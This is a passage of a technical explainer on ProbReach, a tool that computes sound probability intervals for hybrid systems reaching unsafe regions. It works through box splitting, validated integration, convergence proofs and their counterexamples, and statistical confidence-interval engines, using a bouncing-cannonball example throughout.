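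1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and a single box that covers the whole parameter range.
2. Test every box on the list.
3. If a box is inside the goal set, add its probability to the lower bound.
4. If a box is outside, subtract its probability from the upper bound.
5. If a box is undecided, halve each of its sides and put the pieces on the list for the next round.
6. Stop when the interval is no wider than a chosen width ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

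### Closing in on 0.366

As an example, the algorithm can be applied to the cannonball with a launch speed of 25, an angle of 45 degrees and K uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 0.9. Shmarov's model gives K no distribution, so the uniform one is only an illustration. It makes the arithmetic easy because the probability of a box is its width divided by 0.4.

| Splits | Newly decided box | Its probability | Interval |
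|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | – | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.7, outside | 0.5 | [0, 0.5] |
| 2 | 0.8 to 0.9, inside | 0.25 | [0.25, 0.5] |
| 3 | 0.7 to 0.75, outside | 0.125 | [0.25, 0.375] |
| 4 | 0.775 to 0.8, inside | 0.0625 | [0.3125, 0.375] |

Each split produces one half that the solver can decide and one that contains the threshold at K ≈ 0.7537, so the probability interval halves in width each time. After ten splits it runs from 0.36523 to 0.36622. The exact probability is about 0.36586.

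Changing the distribution of K changes the probabilities and the intervals in the table, but not the verdicts. For example, if K clusters around 0.7, with the triangular density that gave a probability of 0.268, the box from 0.8 to 0.9 has a probability of 0.125 and the box from 0.7 to 0.75 has a probability of 0.21875. The four splits then give the intervals [0, 0.5], [0.125, 0.5], [0.125, 0.281] and [0.195, 0.281]. Someone who has kept the verdicts can therefore try a new distribution without calling the solver again, although the boxes may need further splitting where the new distribution puts more weight.

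### Stopping early

The interval contains the true probability throughout the run, because the lower bound counts only boxes that the solver has proved to be inside the goal set, and the upper bound excludes only boxes that it has proved to be outside. The interval's width is the total probability of the boxes still undecided.

Shmarov and Zuliani designed ProbReach to print the interval whenever it changes, so a user with a deadline can stop the run and keep the latest result. A user may also need less precision than expected. If a safety rule allows a probability of at most 0.4, three splits are enough to show that the cannonball complies, because the upper bound is then 0.375. A limit of 0.366 would take twelve splits because it is so close to the true value.

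False alarms widen the interval, but it still contains the true probability. With K uniform, Shmarov's run at δ = 0.001 left two boxes undecided, so the probability lies between 0.365844 and 0.365876. The smaller δ that removed the false alarm lowers the upper bound to 0.365860 and halves the interval's width.

Sorting boxes into inside, outside and undecided is older than ProbReach and has other uses. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) applies it to probabilistic models that divide space into cells, each containing the points nearest to a given centre. These cells have flat boundaries, so a few linear inequalities are enough to test a box. ProbReach has to call a solver that handles differential equations, so testing each box takes far more computation.

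### The probability of a box

When K is uniform, the probability of a box is the fraction of K's range that it covers. For a normally distributed launch speed, it is the area under a bell curve over the box, which has no elementary formula. ProbReach needs guaranteed bounds on this area because an ordinary numerical approximation could put one end of the interval on the wrong side of the true probability.

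It gets them from Simpson's rule, which approximates the area under a curve f between c and d using the curve's height at both ends and at the midpoint m:

∫ f(x) dx = (d − c)/6 · (f(c) + 4f(m) + f(d)) − (d − c)⁵/2880 · f⁗(γ)

The last term is the exact error of the approximation. It contains the fourth derivative of f at some point γ between c and d. The value of γ is unknown, but interval arithmetic can bound the fourth derivative over the whole range from c to d, which also bounds the error.

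In one example, launch speed is normally distributed with mean 25 and standard deviation 3, and the box covers speeds from 25 to 28. If K = 0.9 and the angle is 45 degrees, a ball needs a speed of about 23.27 to reach 100, so the whole box is inside the goal set. Simpson's rule estimates the box's probability as 0.34153. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the box runs from 0 to 1, where the fourth derivative of the normal density lies between −0.484 and 1.197. Dividing these bounds by 2,880 and subtracting the results from the estimate gives a guaranteed range of 0.34111 to 0.34170, which contains the true value of 0.34134.

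ProbReach then uses only the lower end of this range. For a box inside the goal set, it adds 0.34111 to the lower bound, and for a box with the same probability outside the goal set, it would subtract 0.34111 from the upper bound. Either way, the interval ends up slightly wider than necessary. Using the upper end, 0.34170, could make the interval so narrow that it excludes the true probability.

Tightening the bounds takes little computation. Applying the rule separately to the two halves of this box reduces the width of the range from 0.00058 to 0.000018, a factor of 32. The procedure gives each piece a share of the total permitted uncertainty in proportion to its length, and keeps halving pieces until the uncertainty in each one's area is below its share. ProbReach does these calculations with an interval arithmetic library, so the bounds hold despite rounding errors.

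Shmarov's procedure requires the density to have five continuous derivatives, but the triangular density has a corner at K = 0.7. The error formula therefore fails for any box that contains this corner in its interior. A user can avoid this by first splitting the range at 0.7, as the example above happens to do. The density is then a straight line on each side, so Simpson's rule is exact.

In the first versions of ProbReach, Shmarov and Zuliani ran the integration over the entire range before calling the solver, and used the resulting pieces as the first boxes to test. The shape of the density therefore determined the first cuts, which could be far from the boundary of the goal set. In the thesis, the solver tests large boxes first, although ProbReach also has an option to divide the random parameters' ranges in advance.

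### Several random parameters

With several independent random parameters, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Suppose there are n parameters, and the probability of each side lies in an interval from e to e + x, where e can differ from side to side. The product then lies between the product of all the lower ends and the product of all the upper ends. The gap between these two is largest when every e equals 1, the highest value a probability can have, and there it is

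(1 + x)ⁿ − 1

With n parameters, each integral must be roughly n times as precise as the final product. For four parameters and a total precision of 0.001, x has to be about 0.00025. Halving the interval once more reduces the error of Simpson's rule by a factor of about 32, so integration adds little to the computation that several parameters require.

Discrete parameters are simpler because the user supplies their probabilities exactly. For a cannonball with a random speed and three possible angles, the algorithm in effect computes one interval for each angle and adds the intervals, weighted by the angles' probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01.

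If every random parameter is discrete, each undecided combination of values adds its full probability to the width of the interval. Suppose the speed is fixed at 25 and K at 0.9. At 45 degrees the ball reaches 100, but at 30 and 60 degrees it lands at 99.97. With a coarse δ, the solver may leave both 30 and 60 degrees undecided, giving an interval from 0.9 to 1. The true probability is 0.9, and only a smaller δ can narrow the interval.

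### Cutting off the tails

A normally distributed speed can take any value, but a delta-complete solver accepts only bounded ranges, so ProbReach cuts off both tails of the distribution. The user's target width ε includes an allowance κ for the probability cut off. Shmarov's procedure widens the range until validated integration shows that it contains at least 1 − κ of the probability. For a launch speed with mean 25 and standard deviation 3, κ = 0.0001 requires a range from about 13.3 to 36.7. With n such parameters, each range must contain a probability of at least the nth root of 1 − κ.

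ProbReach never tests the speeds outside this range. It counts them in the upper bound, as if all of them led to the unsafe region, and leaves them out of the lower bound, as if none did. For the cannonball with K = 0.7, balls faster than 36.7 reach 100 and balls slower than 13.3 don't. The two groups are equally likely, so half of the probability outside the range belongs to speeds that reach 100.

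The algorithm needs no separate step for this because its upper bound starts at 1, which already includes the tails, and it never subtracts them. The pseudocode that Shmarov and Zuliani published before the thesis nevertheless adds the tail probability at the end. This double counting is harmless because it only raises the upper bound a little.

The choice of κ matters most for rare events. If the true probability is one in ten million, a tail of 0.0001 keeps the upper bound at 0.0001 or more, about a thousand times too high, however long ProbReach runs. For a normal distribution, reducing κ from 0.0001 to 0.000000001 extends the range only from 3.9 to 6.1 standard deviations on either side of the mean. A distribution whose tails fall off more slowly would need a much wider range, and larger boxes are harder for the solver.

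Shmarov tested the whole procedure on the cannonball with K fixed at 0.7 and both speed and angle random. The landing formula gives a probability of 0.392964374 for this case. For a target width of 0.001, ProbReach returned an interval from 0.392681179 to 0.393270279, which contains this value. For a target width of 0.00001, it returned an interval from 0.392956194 to 0.392963577. The upper end of this second interval is about 0.0000008 below the exact value, although the thesis describes the interval as containing it.

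The discrepancy is tiny, but the algorithm as written cannot produce it if the solver's verdicts are correct. It may be a misprint, or the program may depart from the algorithm, for instance by leaving part of the tail out of the upper bound. The proof that the interval contains the probability is about the algorithm, so it applies to the printed numbers only if the code implements every step correctly.

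### A separate interval for each range of K

When K is nondeterministic, as in Shmarov's model, ProbReach divides the range of K into boxes and computes an interval for each one. The interval must contain the reachability probability for every K in its box.

The solver tests a range of K together with a range of speeds at a given angle. At 45 degrees, with K between 0.5 and 0.525, a ball launched at 28 or more reaches 100 for every K in the range, so those speeds count towards the lower bound. A ball slower than about 27.72 never reaches 100, so ProbReach can subtract those speeds from the upper bound. Between these two speeds, the outcome depends on K, so ProbReach can reduce this band only by narrowing the range of K, not by splitting the speeds further.

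Narrowing the range of K also does not help much if the speed boxes are too coarse, so the algorithm alternates between splitting boxes and halving the range. It tests each speed box once, splits the undecided ones, and then checks whether the interval for this range of K is narrow enough. If it isn't, the algorithm halves the range of K. Both halves start with the interval found so far and the list of undecided speed boxes. This is safe because whatever holds for every K in a range also holds for every K in either half.

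The splitting could go on forever if the probability jumps at some value of K. The user therefore also sets a minimum size, and ProbReach stops splitting a range of K once it is that small, however wide its probability interval is.

With a minimum size of 0.05, the range from 0.5 to 0.9 should produce eight boxes. Shmarov's run produced 14, because rounding made six of the eight appear slightly wider than 0.05 and ProbReach split them once more. Three of the resulting intervals are shown here beside the true range of probabilities, calculated from the landing formula:

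| Range of K | ProbReach's interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.525 | 0.144 to 0.172 | 0.147 to 0.170 |
| 0.65 to 0.7 | 0.311 to 0.427 | 0.319 to 0.393 |
| 0.85 to 0.9 | 0.605 to 0.697 | 0.626 to 0.696 |

Most of the width in each row comes from how much the probability varies within the range of K. The rest comes from speed boxes that ProbReach had not split finely enough when it reached the minimum size for K. This excess is considerable in the second row, where the upper bound is 0.427 although 0.393 would also be valid.

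Shmarov acknowledges the problem and also its opposite, where the algorithm splits K without improving the interval. As a partial remedy, he suggests dividing the random parameters' ranges beforehand until each box has a probability below some fraction of ε. The run in the table already used this option. Reducing the minimum size to 0.01 produced 64 narrower intervals.

The same loop works for models without random parameters. ProbReach adds a random parameter that has no effect on the system. Each range of K then gets [1, 1] if it is inside the goal set, [0, 0] if it is outside, and [0, 1] if it is undecided. Together, these intervals map the goal set. Shmarov obtained the two undecided boxes near K = 0.7537 this way.

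### How the number of boxes grows

With one parameter and one threshold, each split leaves one undecided box and halves the width of the interval, so a width of 0.001 takes ten splits and 0.000001 takes twenty. Ten splits require testing only 21 boxes, including the initial one.

A second parameter changes this. Suppose the launch speed is also random and uniform between 20 and 30, again for illustration, while the angle stays at 45 degrees. The parameter box is now a rectangle, and the boundary of the goal set is a curve across it, from a speed of 28 at K = 0.5 to 23.27 at K = 0.9. Every small rectangle the curve passes through remains undecided.

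Each round cuts every undecided rectangle into four. After ten rounds, the curve passes through 1,509 rectangles, which together have a probability of 0.0014. An eleventh round leaves 3,017 undecided but reduces the interval's width to 0.0007. By then the solver has tested 12,065 rectangles, compared with 21 boxes for a similar width when only K was random. This count assumes that the solver raises no false alarms, which would require more tests.

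The general rule follows from the same geometry. Scale the parameter space to a cube with n dimensions and sides of length 1, and divide it into small boxes with sides of length h. A smooth boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so it passes through a number of boxes proportional to h^−(n−1). Each box has a volume of hⁿ, so the undecided boxes have a total volume proportional to h. If the probability density is bounded, their total probability is at most proportional to h as well. Getting the interval down to a width of e therefore requires an h of about the same size as e, and this leaves on the order of

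e^−(n−1)

undecided boxes. For a width of 0.001, this means about a thousand boxes with two parameters, a million with three and a billion with four. At one second per box, a billion boxes would take a single processor more than 30 years. The actual number depends on the area of the boundary and on how the probability is distributed around it, but every additional parameter multiplies the estimate by another factor of 1/e. Nondeterministic parameters count towards n too, because ProbReach has to split their ranges as well.

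With four parameters, accepting a width of 0.05 instead of 0.01 reduces the estimate by a factor of 125. Shmarov had to accept this larger width for a model of anaesthesia with four random parameters. Memory can also run out, because the algorithm must store every undecided box until the next round.

The estimate assumes a smooth boundary. In a model with many jumps, the goal set can consist of many separate pieces or have a heavily folded boundary, which leaves more boxes undecided at every box size. If the boundary has folds at every scale, like a coastline, the number of boxes grows faster than the formula predicts.

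Some of ProbReach's computation is unnecessary because it halves every side of a box even when only one parameter matters. If the second random parameter were the ball's mass instead of its speed, it would have no effect on where the ball lands, because the model ignores air resistance. The boundary would then be a straight line at K ≈ 0.7537, and splitting K alone would leave one undecided box after ten rounds. Halving the mass as well would leave 1,024 undecided boxes with the same range of K and different ranges of mass.

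Shmarov proposes using sensitivity analysis to measure how strongly each parameter affects the system, and so which sides are worth splitting. The published algorithm tests undecided boxes in the order in which it created them. Testing those with the highest probability first would narrow the interval sooner in a run that has to stop early. Neither change removes the exponential growth when all the parameters matter, because the boundary still crosses on the order of e^−(n−1) boxes.

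## When the interval can be made as narrow as one likes

Splitting more boxes takes more time, so it is worthwhile only if it keeps narrowing the interval. Soundness means that the interval always contains the reachability probability. Convergence is the separate claim that, for any width ε > 0 the user chooses, the algorithm eventually returns an interval no wider than ε.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since the interval from 0 to 1 is sound for every model. ProbReach's intervals are sound for every value of δ. Convergence is harder to prove, and the first published proof has a gap.

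### The proof from 2014

Shmarov and Zuliani claimed convergence for all systems whose parameters are random and continuous. For a single parameter with a bounded range, they argue as follows:

1. If the solver leaves a range undecided, that range contains a smaller one that lies entirely inside the goal set or entirely outside it.
2. With a small enough δ, the solver can decide the smaller range.
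3. ProbReach can therefore remove a piece from every undecided range, so the undecided part keeps shrinking.
4. Hence the probability of the undecided part tends to zero.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because a sequence such as 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on can decrease forever without falling below 0.5. The last line of the proof also does not prove convergence. It shows only that the width is at most ε for some ε, which is always true for ε = 1, while convergence requires this for every ε. Step 2 is also doubtful, since it assumes that a false formula stays false if the weakening is small enough.

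### A cart that starts on the edge

Shmarov's thesis contains an example in which step 2 fails. A parameter p is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the reach formula is true if −p·t > 0 at some time t between 0 and 1. The formula could describe a cart that starts at position 0 and moves at a constant velocity of −p, where every position above 0 is unsafe. The cart enters the unsafe region immediately if p is negative and never enters it otherwise, so the reachability probability is 0.5.

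The weakened condition is −p·t > −δ, which every p satisfies at t = 0. When p is between 0 and 1, the reach formula is therefore false but all its weakenings are true, and a delta-complete solver may return "delta-sat" however small δ is. The procedure in Gao and colleagues' proof always does, because m is exactly 0 here and the computed value never falls below the threshold for "unsat". The miss formula is true for these values of p, so the solver returns "delta-sat" for it too, and every box between 0 and 1 stays undecided.

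Negative values of p don't cause this problem. For the box from −1 to −0.1, the miss formula has m = −0.1, so any δ below 0.1 guarantees an "unsat" answer. The lower bound of the probability interval therefore rises towards 0.5, while the upper bound stays at 1. The interval is sound, but its width never falls below 0.5.

Changing the model so that the unsafe region starts at 0.001 instead of 0 solves the problem. The reach formula then has m = −0.001 for every p from 0 to 1, and ProbReach can decide those boxes with a small enough δ. The interval converges, although to 0.4995 instead of 0.5.

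### Robust at every parameter value

Shmarov adds a condition to the convergence theorem in the thesis (Theorem 3.1). For any chosen ε, the algorithm returns an interval narrower than ε if the system has no invariants, all its parameters are random and continuous, and both the reach formula and the miss formula are robust at every parameter value.

A formula is robust if it is true, or if it stays false under some positive weakening. The theorem has to mention both formulas because, as Gao and colleagues note, the negation of a robust formula may not be robust.

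The new condition excludes the cart, but it also excludes the cannonball. When K = √0.568, the ball lands at exactly 100, so the miss formula is false. Its weakening replaces "lands short of 100" with "lands short of 100 + δ", which is true for every positive δ, so the miss formula is not robust at this value of K.

The same thing happens at the boundary of any goal set. Let m(p) be the number m for the reach formula at a single parameter value p. Negating a formula reverses the signs and swaps maxima with minima, so the miss formula's number is −m(p). If m(p) is nonzero, both formulas are robust. If it is zero, one of them is false but becomes true under every weakening.

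Gao and colleagues' construction makes m a computable, and therefore continuous, function of p. Every neighborhood of a boundary point contains values of p for which the system reaches the unsafe region and m is at least 0, and values for which it misses the region and m is at most 0. Because m is continuous, it must be 0 at the boundary point.

The theorem therefore applies only if the goal set has no boundary within the parameter box. Such a set is either empty or the whole box, so the reachability probability is 0 or 1. Shmarov nevertheless illustrates the theorem with a cannonball example in which the probability is about 0.393.

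### Why the exceptions need only have probability zero

A weaker condition is enough for convergence, namely that the values of p with m(p) = 0 have a total probability of zero. The cannonball meets this condition with the formula for the landing distance, because m is zero at only one value of K.

To prove convergence, suppose m(p) = −c for some c > 0. Since m is continuous, it is below −c/2 near p. In each round, ProbReach halves every side of an undecided box and reduces δ. After enough rounds, δ is less than c/2 and any box that still contains p is so small that m is below −c/2 throughout it. The reach formula for this box is then false even after weakening, so the solver must return "unsat" and the box is outside the goal set. If m(p) is positive, the same reasoning applied to the miss formula shows that the box is inside the goal set.

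Every p with m(p) ≠ 0 thus leaves the undecided region after a finite number of rounds, so only values with m(p) = 0 can remain in every round. Since each round's undecided region lies within the previous one, its probability tends to the probability of the values that always remain, which is zero by assumption. The tails and the integration errors also add to the interval's width, but the user can make both as small as necessary.

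The proof also shows that, when the condition fails, the width under Gao and colleagues' procedure tends to the probability that m(p) = 0. For the cart, m(p) is zero whenever p is between 0 and 1, so the width tends to 0.5.

Computable analysis, the study of what programs can compute about real numbers, has a more general result of this kind. *Effective recurrence for computable measure-preserving transformations* (2026) calls a set almost decidable if a program can confirm that some points belong to it and that others do not, and these points together have probability 1 and come arbitrarily close to every point. A program can compute the probability of such a set to any precision. Under the weaker condition, the goal set is almost decidable as long as every box has a positive probability, because a program can confirm when m(p) is positive and when it is negative.

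Users cannot always check in advance whether convergence is guaranteed. Gao and colleagues prove that if no program can decide the truth of every formula in some class, then no program can decide which of those formulas keep their truth value under a given weakening. But a user who already has a narrow interval does not need a convergence theorem, because the interval is sound whether or not convergence is guaranteed.

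### When the model contains an equation

ProbReach uses the exact condition "height = 0" instead of the formula for the landing distance, and this equality can keep a delta-complete solver from ever placing a box inside the goal set. The solver treats the equality as −|height| ≥ 0, whose left-hand side is never positive, so m(K) is exactly zero for every K in the goal set. These values of K have a total probability of 0.366 if K is uniformly distributed, so even the weaker condition fails.

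A solver that did only what the definition requires could therefore leave the lower bound at 0. The narrow intervals ProbReach computes for the cannonball example show that its solver does better in practice.

The difficulty comes from how delta-weakening treats equations. The ball's path crosses ground level, and a slight disturbance would change when it lands but not whether it does. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2013) account for this in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, where they call a formula robust if small continuous changes do not affect whether it has a solution.

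Franek and colleagues give an algorithm for a class of formulas that includes systems of n equations in n unknowns. The algorithm is correct whenever it stops, and it always stops if the formula is robust. For a fixed K, the ball's two landings give such a system, with two equations in two unknown flight times. Franek and colleagues also prove that the result does not extend to all first-order formulas, in which the number of equations need not match the number of unknowns.

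### A goal set that contains no box

Shmarov's proof also relies on the shape of the goal set. A lemma in the thesis shows that any box with sides of positive length either lies entirely in the goal set or contains a smaller box entirely outside it. This is true when the goal set is closed. However, the lemma does not imply Shmarov's conclusion that boxes can fill the goal set and its complement as completely as one likes.

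One counterexample is a fat Cantor set. To build it, we start with the interval from 0 to 1 and remove a piece of length 1/4 from the middle, then a piece of length 1/16 from the middle of each of the two remaining parts, then 1/64 from each of the four parts after that, and so on forever. The removed pieces have a total length of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the remaining points also have a total length of 1/2. Yet they contain no interval, because every remaining part gets cut again.

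Suppose p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the system reaches the unsafe region exactly when p belongs to this set. This can be expressed as the computable condition that the distance from p to the nearest point of the set is at most 0. The reachability probability is 0.5. The upper bound falls towards 0.5 as the solver finds boxes in the gaps, but the lower bound stays at 0 because no box fits inside the set. A more precise solver could make the interval for the cart converge, but even a perfect solver could not make this one converge.

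The fat Cantor set is also a counterexample to step 4 of the 2014 proof. Part of every undecided range is eventually decided, yet half of the total length remains undecided.

The fat Cantor set fails because it is its own boundary, which therefore has probability 0.5. *Effective symbolic dynamics, random points, statistical behavior, complexity and entropy* (Galatolo, Hoyrup and Rojas, 2008) defines continuity sets as those whose boundary has probability zero. According to *Randomness on Computable Probability Spaces* (2009), every almost decidable set is a continuity set, so the fat Cantor set is not almost decidable.

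An engineer is unlikely to meet such a goal set, because the boundary has zero volume if the model uses only functions such as polynomials, sines and exponentials over bounded ranges. The cart is an example of a more realistic problem. Half of the probability stays undecided even though the boundary of its goal set is the single point p = 0.

### Discrete random parameters

A single value of a discrete parameter can have a positive probability, so one exception is enough to prevent convergence. Suppose K is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, each with probability 1/3, and the unsafe region starts at exactly 5125/49 (about 104.59), where the ball lands if K = 0.8. The solver can place 0.9 inside the goal set and 0.7 outside, but m is zero at 0.8. With Gao and colleagues' procedure, the interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3 for every sufficiently small δ, although the true probability is 2/3.

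Shmarov and Zuliani acknowledged in 2014 that a narrow interval may be impossible when all the random parameters are discrete. The thesis's algorithm reduces δ only when it halves the sides of a box, and a single combination of discrete values has no sides to halve. So even if m is not zero, the user may have to choose a smaller δ and run the program again.

If the model also has continuous random parameters, the result is a weighted average of intervals, so it can be made narrower than ε if each of those intervals can. However, adding a continuous parameter does not guarantee this. For example, making the ball's mass random would leave K = 0.8 undecided, because the mass does not affect where the ball lands.

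### Nondeterministic parameters

Shmarov and Zuliani do not guarantee any particular interval width when a model has nondeterministic parameters, because the same random value may lead to the unsafe region for some values of those parameters but not for others.

The interval can be wide even if the probability is the same for every value of the nondeterministic parameter. Suppose a wheel stops at a uniformly random angle and half of its rim is unsafe. The position of the unsafe half is nondeterministic. The reachability probability is 0.5 for every position, but each stopping angle is unsafe for some positions and safe for others, so an interval that covers all positions at once must run from 0 to 1. Dividing the positions into 100 equal ranges gives an interval from 0.49 to 0.51 for each range.

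Splitting works here because, for any fixed position, the wheel has zero probability of stopping exactly on the edge of the unsafe half. More generally, the convergence proof still applies if the random values with m = 0 have probability zero for each fixed value of the nondeterministic parameters. A finite number of ranges is then enough to make every interval narrower than ε.

The condition fails for the cannonball model with a speed of exactly 25 and a random angle. Its reachability probability jumps at K = √0.568, where m is zero for the 45-degree angle, which has a probability of 0.9. The jump disappears when the speed is also random. Shmarov ran that model without a minimum size for the ranges of K, and every interval was narrower than the chosen width of 0.01.

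### What "guaranteed" depends on

The soundness proof assumes that the solver's "unsat" answers are correct. Their correctness depends on the solver's code and on the bounds it computes for the solutions of differential equations. ProbReach must also translate the model into the right formulas, and the 2014 miss formula was not always right.

The box probabilities also depend on interval arithmetic. The library must round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, since a single rounding in the wrong direction can exclude the true value. The proof does not rule out errors in ProbReach's own code either.

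Even a flawless program guarantees its result only for the model. The cannonball model ignores air resistance, so its interval may not contain the probability for a real ball. An error in the assumed distribution of K would also change the result. The user must declare a bounded range for each state variable, and if a real ball could exceed the declared height limit, the model would describe a different system.

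The probability also depends on the limits on time and jumps. With K uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 0.9, the ball lands at 100 or beyond after one bounce with probability 0.366. If two bounces are allowed, the third hop adds K⁴ times the length of the first, and the probability rises to 0.660. With no limit on the number of bounces, it is 0.745. An interval around 0.366 is correct for one bounce, but it greatly understates the probability that the ball eventually gets that far.

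## Confidence intervals when exact enclosures cost too much

The number of boxes that the formal engine must test grows exponentially with the number of parameters. ProbReach's statistical engine instead draws parameter values at random, tests each draw, and returns a confidence interval that contains the reachability probability at a confidence level the user chooses, such as 99%. The number of draws does not depend on the number of random parameters.

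### Testing one draw at a time

Shmarov objects that estimating a probability by simulating the system many times and counting how often it reaches the unsafe region assumes one can always tell whether a given draw of the parameters leads there. No program can do this for every hybrid system. An ordinary simulator also advances in small time steps, so it can miss a brief visit to the region.

The statistical engine checks each draw with the same solver test that the formal engine applies to boxes. A draw is a single point, so unlike a box it cannot contain both parameter values that reach the unsafe region and values that don't. If a draw stays undecided, the cause is usually a false alarm from the solver. The engine counts an undecided draw as a miss in the lower estimate and as a hit in the upper one. For any δ, the share of draws that actually reach the unsafe region lies between these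 two estimates.

Suppose K is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 0.9, and the engine tests 10,000 random draws of it. The solver places 3,650 inside the goal set and 6,330 outside, and leaves 20 undecided. The lower estimate is therefore 0.3650 and the upper estimate 0.3670. At 99% confidence, the allowance for chance is 0.0163 on each side, so the interval runs from 0.3487 to 0.3833 and contains the exact probability, which is about 0.3659. The undecided draws account for only 0.002 of the interval's width.

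Discarding undecided draws is simpler but can give a badly wrong answer. For the cart that starts on the edge of the unsafe region, a solver can confirm that negative values of p are inside the goal set but may leave all the others undecided. Without the undecided draws, every remaining draw is a hit and the estimate is 1, although the true probability is 0.5. Counting the undecided draws once as misses and once as hits gives an interval from about 0.5 to 1. More draws cannot make this interval much narrower, because the gap between the two estimates tends to the probability that the solver leaves a draw undecided. A smaller δ usually closes the gap, though not for the cart. The user has to choose δ in advance because the statistical engine does not reduce it during a run.

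### How many draws are enough

By Hoeffding's inequality, if n independent draws each count as 0 or 1, their average exceeds its expected value by z or more with probability at most e^(−2nz²). The same bound applies to the probability that the average falls short by z or more.

Shmarov subtracts z from the lower estimate and adds z to the upper one. The expected value of the lower estimate is at most the true probability, so the lower end of the interval can be too high only if the estimate exceeds its expected value by at least z. The same argument covers the upper end. The interval therefore misses the true probability with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nz²). Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired confidence, gives the number of draws:

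n = ln(2/(1 − c)) / (2z²)

For z = 0.005 and c = 0.99, this comes to 105,967 draws. When Shmarov and Zuliani first compared ProbReach with ordinary simulation, they used ln(1/(1 − c)) instead, which gives 92,104. That formula allows for error on only one side, so with 92,104 draws Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only 98% confidence for a two-sided interval.

Shmarov's thesis gives the two-sided formula but reports 119,780 draws for the same settings. All the sample sizes in that table fit the formula if ln(2/(1 − c)) is replaced with ln(4/(1 − c) − 1), so the program apparently used a stricter formula than the published algorithm. The extra 13% of draws take more time but do not weaken the guarantee.

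These runs used the cannonball with K fixed at 0.7 and both speed and angle random. The exact probability is 0.392964, and all four intervals contained it. With δ = 0.001, the interval was 0.010065 wide instead of 0.01, which implies that about eight of the 119,780 draws were undecided. Reducing δ to 0.000001 brought the width down to 0.01.

A 99% confidence level means that, over many runs, at most one interval in a hundred should miss the true probability on average. A reader cannot tell from an interval whether it is one of the misses. The guarantee also assumes independent draws from the stated distribution, while ProbReach uses pseudo-random numbers from the GNU Scientific Library.

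### Stopping as soon as the draws suffice

The sample size from Hoeffding's inequality has to be large enough for every possible probability, including 0.5, where results vary most from draw to draw. If the true probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly all the draws give the same result and far fewer are needed. The engine's second method, Bayesian sequential estimation, takes advantage of this by checking after each draw whether it can stop.

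The method treats the unknown probability as random and starts from a prior distribution, which describes what one assumes about it before any draws. Shmarov uses Beta distributions, which cover the range from 0 to 1 and have two shape parameters, α and β. After s hits in n draws, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior, a Beta distribution with parameters α + s and β + n − s. If α and β are both 1, the prior is uniform and has the same effect as one extra hit and one extra miss, so four hits in ten draws give a posterior mean of 5/12, or about 0.417.

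Undecided draws again lead to two posteriors, one counting them as misses and the other as hits. The interval extends from z below the mean of the first to z above the mean of the second. The engine uses both posteriors to compute a lower bound on the probability that the interval contains the true value, and stops when this bound reaches c. Shmarov proves that the engine eventually stops with probability 1.

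The table compares the number of draws for K = 0.7:

| Interval width | Confidence | Hoeffding formula | Shmarov's Hoeffding runs | Shmarov's Bayesian runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 105,967 | 119,780 | 63,352 |
| 0.005 | 99% | 423,866 | 479,117 | 253,363 |
| 0.005 | 99.9% | 608,073 | 663,504 | 412,977 |

Shmarov says the Bayesian method needs almost half as many draws as the Hoeffding method. Part of that saving comes from Hoeffding runs that used more draws than the formula requires. In the first row, the Bayesian method saves 47% compared with the actual Hoeffding run but 40% compared with the formula.

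For large samples, the Bayesian count is close to q²·p(1 − p)/z², where p is the true probability and q is 2.576 for 99% confidence and 3.291 for 99.9%. This gives about 63,300 for the first row. The count falls as p moves away from 0.5 because p(1 − p) is largest there. For K = 0.5, where p is 0.147, an interval of width 0.005 at 99.9% confidence took 215,742 draws instead of 412,977.

The saving comes with a different kind of guarantee, because the Bayesian 99% depends on the prior, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true probability is. A uniform prior has little effect after 60,000 draws, but it can matter if the engine stops after a few hundred draws with no hits.

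### Counting every alarm as a hit

*SReach* (Wang, Zuliani and colleagues, 2014) had already combined random sampling with a delta-complete solver. It calls dReach once for each draw and counts every "delta-sat" answer as a hit. It does not check a miss formula, so it estimates the probability that the weakened model reaches the unsafe region, which is at least as high as the true probability. In the example with 10,000 draws, SReach would count the 20 undecided draws as hits and estimate the probability as 0.3670. For the cart, its estimate could be 1.

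Wang and colleagues state that SReach always decides correctly whether a draw reaches the unsafe region, but this is true only of its "unsat" answers. Even so, if the upper end of SReach's confidence interval is below the permitted limit, the true probability is too, with the stated confidence. The lower end provides no evidence that the system is dangerous, because every draw counted as reaching the unsafe region might be a false alarm.

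SReach can handle some models that ProbReach cannot, including those in which a jump has a random outcome or resets a quantity to a random value. For a jump whose two outcomes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, SReach adds a random variable that takes the value 1 or 2 with these probabilities and makes the outcome depend on that value. If there are few combinations of outcomes, the same draw comes up repeatedly, and SReach reuses the stored answer. In one example, this reduced the average time per draw from 17 seconds to 5.

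SReach draws all these outcomes before dReach looks for a run that reaches the unsafe region. So if the model also contains free choices, dReach can match an early choice to a random outcome that should not be known until later. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this overestimates the probability. In the earlier example with a free choice x and a random y, choosing x after y is drawn raised the probability from 0.2 to 1.

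Users who only need to know whether the probability exceeds a limit can run a hypothesis test in SReach instead of computing a confidence interval. One such test, the sequential probability ratio test, stops sampling once there is strong enough evidence for either answer, which can happen quickly when the probability is far from the limit.

### Searching for the most dangerous value of K

A nondeterministic K has no distribution to draw from, so Shmarov uses the cross-entropy method to search for the value that makes the probability highest or lowest:

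1. Draw some values of K from a normal distribution centred on the middle of its range.
2. For each value, estimate the reachability probability with the Bayesian method.
3. Keep the best few values, called the elite.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the elite and repeat, until the distribution is narrow enough.

Cross-entropy measures how much one distribution differs from another. Fitting the search distribution to the elite samples brings it closer to a distribution concentrated on the best values.

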